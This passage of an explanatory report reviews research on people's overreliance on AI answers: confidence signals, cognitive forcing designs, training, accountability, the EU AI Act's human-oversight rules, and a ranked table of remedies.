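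People rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 on a scale from 1 to 5, and wrong ones at 3.63. The wrong answer to a drug question gave a starting dose five times too high. Among people who saw some signal of confidence, high confidence raised the rating from 3.62 to 3.77. Confidence therefore affected ratings about as much as correctness did, and both effects were small. The experiment didn't measure whether people accepted or checked the answers, but it gives no reason to expect that signaling confidence would have a large effect on either.

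Interviews with eight users suggest that a confidence percentage may fail to guide checking partly because people interpret it differently. Some took "85% confident" to mean an 85% chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the source. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already checked, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that".

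### Making people decide first

Some interfaces interrupt people instead of informing them. Researchers call these designs cognitive forcing functions, a term from medicine and aviation, where a checklist or compulsory pause makes people think before they act. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three versions in *To Trust or to Think*. In one, people had to make their own decision before they saw the AI's suggestion. In another, they had to wait 30 seconds for it, and in the third, click a button to see it.

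In the experiment, 199 participants looked at pictures of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a replacement that would taste similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in three quarters of the meals. The table shows how often participants identified it.

| Help | All meals | Meals the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
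| AI suggestion shown at once, with an explanation | 56% | 8% |
| AI suggestion with cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% |

With forcing, people accepted 48% of the AI's wrong identifications, down from 64% without it, but their accuracy over all the meals did not improve significantly. The totals imply that when the AI's suggestion was good, people were right about 72% of the time without forcing and about 67% with it. That loss could be due to chance, but it roughly cancelled the gain on the quarter of suggestions that were wrong. If these rates held for a more accurate AI, forcing would lower overall accuracy once the AI was wrong less than about one time in five, and most chatbots are already wrong less often than that on everyday questions.

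People also found the forced versions more complex. Average ratings for trust and for wanting to use the system were slightly lower too, but the differences weren't statistically significant. On meals the AI got wrong, people tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A company that chose its interface by user satisfaction would therefore tend to pick one with which users accepted more of the AI's errors.

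Forcing mostly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, it raised their rate of fully correct decisions from 2% to 11%. The rate among the others rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. Forcing may therefore help least the people most inclined to accept an answer without thinking. The people who gained most were also the ones who disliked the forced versions.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people made decisions about the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, and the failure was again clearest among people who do not much enjoy effortful thinking.

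*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested forcing in a study of 214 people, who reviewed a language model's plans for writing tasks, such as a report based on product reviews, and the drafts it produced. Before judging a draft, some people had to identify the assumptions behind the plan. Others had to work out what would change if one step were different, and a third group did both.

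The question about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding to people's mental load. Doing both exercises was no better and may have been worse. Users thought the "what if" question was more helpful, which is another reason not to choose a remedy by asking people which they prefer. The result suggests that forcing can work on long documents as well as on single recommendations. But overreliance was measured only on bad drafts, and people who became better at rejecting those may also have rejected more good ones.

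Making people decide before they see an ordinary chatbot's answer would waste their time when they have no basis for deciding. People can form their own view about a meal they can see, but someone who asks what Monica drives in an Italian film could only guess.

### Training and accountability

AI literacy courses are popular with employers, but there is little evidence that they make people better at catching errors. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had taken such a course and still fell into what NEJM Clinician calls a "fluency trap".

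Narrower training looks more promising. In Skitka's experiment with pairs, teaching people about both kinds of error reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Letting people watch a system fail might teach them more than a lecture. Vicente and Matute cite work by Vered and colleagues in which people followed wrong advice despite a warning about the AI's limits, but those who had formed a bad first impression of the AI were more reluctant to follow it. A bad first impression also makes people reluctant to follow good advice, so this kind of training would have to show them where the system succeeds as well as where it fails.

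A general course could also backfire. In Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft experiment, people with a moderate knowledge of AI followed its advice more than those with the least. But Blanchard and colleagues cite research by Tully and colleagues in which people who knew less about AI were more receptive to it because it seemed magical to them. Both studies compared people whose knowledge already differed, so neither shows what a course would do. A proper test would randomly assign people to a course and measure, some months later, how often they accepted right and wrong answers from AI.

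Accountability has a mixed record too. Holding airline pilots accountable for their performance did not significantly change how many errors they made. But in an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer automation errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. The pilots may have already felt responsible because safety was part of their job, while students flying a simulator for course credit had no such habit. If so, accountability should help most when people wouldn't otherwise care about the result and they know in advance that someone will judge their accuracy.

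That condition is hard to meet in practice because somebody has to find out whether the answers were right. The rewards and instant feedback in Shaw and Nave's experiment worked partly because the researchers knew the answer to every question. Courts also hold lawyers responsible for invented citations, but only after an opponent or a judge finds them. Such cases keep appearing, which Blanchard and colleagues see as a sign that awareness and policies may not be enough while checking remains optional and laborious.

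TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* (2026) recommends that companies record their chatbots' answers and let users reach a human reviewer before they act on an important answer. A company could then at least discover errors that users missed, but it would not know whether anyone had checked the answers unless it also recorded which sources people opened.

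### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, which include AI for hiring, credit scoring and some medical devices. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, override them and stop them. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely on the output automatically. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

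Under the original act, these duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones them to no later than 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Ordinary chatbots and AI summaries mostly fall outside Article 14. A separate article requires companies to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, but knowing this doesn't help them judge whether a particular answer is right.

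The experiments give reason to doubt that knowing an AI makes mistakes will do much to make people check each recommendation. In Vicente and Matute's first experiment, the students who had read nothing about the AI's accuracy guessed that 22% of its recommendations were wrong. This was the closest of the three groups to the true figure of 17%, yet these students made the most errors on the samples the AI got wrong. In the third experiment, more than 80% of the people who worked with the AI reported noticing mistakes in its recommendations. The group still made errors on about a third of the samples the AI got wrong, compared with 4% for people working alone.

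Vicente and Matute also point out that lawmakers have not defined what adequate human supervision is or what skills it takes. A provider could arguably satisfy the awareness requirement with a paragraph in a manual. The act is more concrete about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. Separate confirmation is important because the pairs who watched the same instruments together in Skitka's simulator missed about as many events as people working alone. A similarly concrete requirement for other systems, such as a regular test with planted errors, would make it possible to measure whether the oversight works.

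### The best-supported remedies and who would pay

The table ranks the remedies by how well the evidence shows that they reduce acceptance of wrong answers without reducing acceptance of right ones.

| Remedy | Evidence | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and immediate feedback | Fewer wrong answers accepted and slightly more right ones; no separate test of feedback | Employers, who must also know the right answers |
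| Links to accurate sources | Fewer wrong answers accepted and more right ones, in one experiment | Developers, who must make the links reliable, and readers who open them |
| Expressed uncertainty | Fewer wrong answers accepted at no overall cost, in an exploratory analysis | Developers, whose product becomes less appealing |
| Deciding first | Fewer wrong answers accepted, but no gain in overall accuracy, and a failure in psychiatry | Users, in time and effort |
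| Warnings about known weaknesses | Promising, but few tests | Developers, who must find and publish the weaknesses |
| General warnings | Several tests with conflicting results | Users, who do all the checking |
| Accountability | Worked with students but not with pilots | Professionals and their employers |
| Training | Reduced one kind of error among students; not enough for physicians | Employers and staff |

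The middle of the ranking is uncertain, and a single good experiment could move a remedy there up or down several places. The top two remedies each give people either a reason to check or an easier way to do it. Liao and Sundar's work on tools for verifying a chatbot's claims is consistent with this. Making people more doubtful without doing either has worked much less well.

Developers have little commercial reason to adopt the better remedies. In the 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, people were less willing to use the AI when it expressed doubt in the first person, with the average intention to use it falling from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5. A developer can add a general warning in one line of text, but this leaves the checking to the user.

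Liability could get companies to check what their chatbots tell customers. Blanchard and colleagues describe the 2024 case *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its website's chatbot. The airline had argued that the chatbot was a separate entity. The correct information was elsewhere on the site, but the tribunal did not expect the customer to have checked.
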